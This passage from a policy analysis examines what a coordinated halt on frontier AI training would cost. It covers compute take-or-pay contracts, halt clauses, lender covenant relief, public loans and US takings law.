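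The saving depends on how much of the supplier's cost is upfront. The table continues the $5 billion example, with one-time costs of either 30 or 70 percent of the price.

| Buyer cancels before | Still owed under take-or-pay | Ceiling if one-time costs are 30% | Ceiling if one-time costs are 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Year 3 | $3 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
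| Year 4 | $2 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Year 5 | $1 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion |

Computing is probably closer to the right-hand column, because chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity to run them. So the government would save less by canceling a computing contract than by canceling, say, a cleaning contract.

The saving could shrink further in a joint halt. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination costs* rules, a contractor generally can't charge the government for items it could reasonably use on other work, so a provider with a queue of customers would have to keep its chips and absorb their cost. But if every other customer had stopped training too, the provider could argue that it had no other use for the chips. Commercial suppliers don't have to follow these rules but would presumably make the same argument.

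### How a joint project could use these rights

Several researchers have proposed that governments develop frontier AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, then decide roughly every one to two years whether to fund a new computing cluster.

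Those decisions would be natural stopping points. If the project ended its computing contracts at the same time, a halt between clusters might cost little. But Belfield also suggests that the project promise to buy the next generation of chips before they exist. If a halt began after that promise, the project would have the same problem Nvidia had with its H20 parts, unless the order had a cancellation ceiling.

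The project would also need money to cancel its contracts. American agencies must generally set aside enough to cover the cost of canceling a multi-year contract. In the 70 percent example, that would be $2.8 billion on top of the first year's $1 billion. This makes the project more expensive to start, but the money would be available on the day of a halt. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has sometimes waived this requirement for particular programs. Waiving it here would be unwise.

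If the project rented from a company such as Oracle, the project's right to leave its contract would not end Oracle's leases. Suppose Oracle rented a building for 15 years at $200 million a year and supplied the project from it on a five-year contract. If the project left after two years, the cost rules might let Oracle claim the rent for the remaining three years of the contract, or $600 million, minus whatever it could earn from the building. Oracle would have to try to sublet the building or end the lease. Oracle itself would probably have to pay most of the $2 billion of rent for the last ten years of the lease.

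A project could avoid some of this by requiring its suppliers to put matching exit rights in their own leases. It could also own its buildings, so that no landlord could threaten to evict it. Belfield expects governments to borrow for a joint project, and they could repay that debt from taxes whether or not the project trained anything. Taxpayers would still bear the cost of an idle cluster.

Allies could leave the partnership, so the agreement should also specify what a departing country still owes. The WPPSS utilities are an example of what can happen to the remaining buyers when a large share of them drops out.

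### Terms that companies could write themselves

Private companies use termination clauses, as governments do. A halt clause could be narrower, suspending part of a customer's payments after a defined event, such as a law or treaty that banned training above a certain amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. A contract could refer to a limit like that so the two sides wouldn't have to argue about what "frontier" means.

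The event that suspends payments should be outside the customer's control. If Anthropic could suspend its payments by announcing a halt, a supplier would reasonably worry that it might do so whenever business was bad. Even a clause that applied only to government orders would give a struggling customer a reason to lobby for such an order. Suppliers could limit that temptation by postponing payments rather than canceling them.

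Suppose a customer pays $1 billion a year for computing, and its supplier needs $600 million of that for rent and loans. During a halt, the customer could pay $600 million for the idle capacity and the other $400 million later, and the supplier could still pay its creditors on time. If Anthropic had such terms for all its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it could defer about $14 billion a year, slightly more than its 2027 shortfall in the joint-halt example. The actual relief would be smaller, since suppliers would be unlikely to defer payment for computing that Anthropic was using to serve customers.

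A short notice period, like Anthropic's 90 days at SpaceXAI, would save the customer more, but the supplier would bear the loss and might want the same right to end the contract. During a chip shortage, a customer might prefer a contract that is harder for either side to end.

Suppliers would probably give up the least by letting customers sublet their computing or switch it to inference, because the payments would stay the same. Like other resale rights, these rights would help customers much less in a joint halt.

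Lenders could agree in advance to relax their covenants during an ordered halt. In the earlier CoreWeave example, temporarily cutting the minimum coverage ratio from 1.35 to 1.0 would let customer payments fall by 25 percent before a breach, and the lenders would still be paid in full. In return, lenders could stop the borrower from paying dividends or taking on new debt. CoreWeave's lenders negotiated looser terms when a data center was late, but negotiation may be harder when many borrowers are in trouble at once.

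Governments could encourage lenders to ease loan terms during a halt. In 2020, Congress let American banks ease loans for borrowers hurt by the pandemic without having to report each change as a troubled debt restructuring. The same approach would only partly help data centers, because many of their lenders are bondholders and private credit funds rather than banks. For those lenders, the relief would have to be written into the loan agreement.

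More time to repay might help a borrower that has run out of cash, which covenant relief doesn't. Suppose a company owes $2 billion at 10 percent interest and repays $500 million of principal a year. If it paid only interest during a one-year halt, its payments that year would fall from $700 million to $200 million. It would finish repaying a year later and pay $200 million more interest in total. The lender would get everything it was owed, whereas the gas producers of the 1980s settled for about 37 cents on the dollar. The main risk to the lender is that the chips securing the loan would be a year older and may not be worth much.

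### Public loans and purchases

A government that ordered a halt could offer standby loans to companies that would be financially sound if training resumed. Anthropic would be unlikely to need one in the first year, but CoreWeave might, given its heavy interest bill. The government could charge a high rate and take a claim on the borrower's chips, but it would still lose money if the halt became permanent. A company that borrowed through a long halt would also end it with more debt.

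If the government rented idle computing, the public would at least get something for its money. Suppose Anthropic had $4 billion of unused computing at Amazon and the government rented it for safety or medical research for $1 billion. Anthropic's loss would fall to $3 billion, and researchers would get computing at a quarter of the usual price. Anthropic's contract would have to allow the transfer, and someone would have to check that the researchers weren't training a frontier model. Inspectors could do much of this checking under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would place them in any facility with more than 16 high-end chips.

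Governments could also pay companies for stopping. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares limits on chip production with a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less. Similar payments to chipmakers might reduce their opposition to a halt. A tax on food processors funded the farm program until the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down in 1936. A levy on AI companies or chip sales would likewise spare taxpayers, but it would have to raise most of its money before the halt, while there were still sales to tax.

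### Would the Constitution require compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and the same rule now applies to the states. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court considered whether banning a business counts as taking it. Peter Mugler owned a Kansas brewery that was worth $10,000 for making beer and no more than $2,500 for anything else. Kansas banned brewing, and the Court held that the state owed him nothing because it had stopped a use it considered harmful rather than taken the brewery.

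The Court took the same view of national limits on alcohol after the First World War. In a 1919 case about whiskey stocks, it noted that the owners had been free to sell for more than seven months before the ban began. But in *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), a brewer who had no grace period also lost.

A closer precedent for a training halt may be *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for more urgent war work, and the order lasted until 1945. The mines had harmed nobody, yet the Court refused compensation, partly because the government had never taken possession of them.

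Modern courts are somewhat more generous to owners. They usually weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court said that the government must generally compensate owners when a rule leaves their land with no economic use. But it added that owners of personal property, which would include chips, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless. In 2002 it held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

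A general ban on training would therefore probably not require compensation, especially if companies could still use their chips for inference. Suppliers would have an even weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a valuable contract to buy steel because the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. By that reasoning, Oracle could not expect the government to replace OpenAI's payments if a training ban led OpenAI to default.

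Scher and colleagues propose that governments gather chips into monitored facilities. Owners who had to move their chips but kept ownership might get little or no compensation. If officials took possession, the owners would probably have a strong claim, but its size would depend heavily on whether a court used the chips' value before or after the ban.

### What plans for a pause say about cost

Published plans mostly discuss other costs. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, about 1 percent or less of what Anthropic alone has committed to pay.

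Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses on the benefits of AI that the world would give up and how an agreement would end. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "would impose costs on industry and financial markets," but do not estimate them. Belfield estimates that a joint project's clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that nationalizing the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions. The plan for the project does not cover how to pause it or leave its contracts.

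Plan A would give companies time to prepare. In its scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A five-year computing contract signed in 2029 would end before the pause, and companies could put halt clauses in the next one. A 15-year lease signed in 2029 would run until 2044, so the tenant would owe rent through the whole pause.

Better contract terms might also help a pause last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long two governments would keep to a pause agreement. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so each year a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier faster. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation possible for about 32 months, a little over half of Plan A's five years, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If companies could postpone chip deliveries during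 a pause, computing power would grow more slowly and a country that cheated would take longer to catch up. Take-or-pay contracts have the opposite effect, because customers must pay for the chips regardless and may as well accept them.

### Objections and replies

Lenders and suppliers would charge for exit rights. In the example above, a halt clause lets the customer postpone $400 million. If the supplier thought there was a 10 percent chance of a halt and assumed it would never be paid that money if one happened, it would want about $40 million more, or 0.8 percent of the $5 billion contract. At a 50 percent chance, it would want $200 million more. Lenders would probably charge more than these expected losses, because a joint halt would trigger every clause at once, so they couldn't spread the risk.

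But lenders already bear some of this risk, since a customer might default in a halt whatever its contract requires. A clause that sets out who pays, and when, could spare them the customer's bankruptcy. A company that believes a halt is likely should be willing to pay for such a clause. Suppliers seem to have less reason to add one to the contracts Anthropic has already signed, unless Anthropic offered something in exchange, such as a longer term.

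Public support could reward the companies that had committed to the largest payments. If the federal government announced that it would cover payments during a halt, an AI company could sign larger contracts knowing that taxpayers shared the risk. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* calls on the government to make clear in advance that it won't rescue the industry. It cites help the industry already gets, including a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centers.

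This is a good reason to prefer loans to gifts and to exclude contracts signed after the support is announced. The government could also charge companies a yearly fee based on their commitments, much as banks pay for deposit insurance. A flat refusal to help would discourage overcommitment only if companies believed it, and they might expect officials to give in once utilities and pension funds were losing money.

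Making contracts cheap to exit could also reduce investment, because a developer that can't count on its rent may not build. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service says that if government agencies canceled contracts without paying, fewer companies would bid and prices would rise. Some supporters of a halt would welcome less construction, but others want plenty of computing for medicine and safety research and would consider it a loss.

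A halt clause could follow the compromise in the government's own multi-year contracts, which an agency can cancel but which let the supplier recover much of its initial spending. One stated aim of the rules for these contracts is to encourage suppliers to invest in equipment. A similar clause for chips could let the supplier recover much of what it spent on them, so that it gave up only the profit on unused computing. The clause would be less help to a landlord that had borrowed against 15 years of rent, and the landlord would probably want a higher rent or a government guarantee before agreeing to it.
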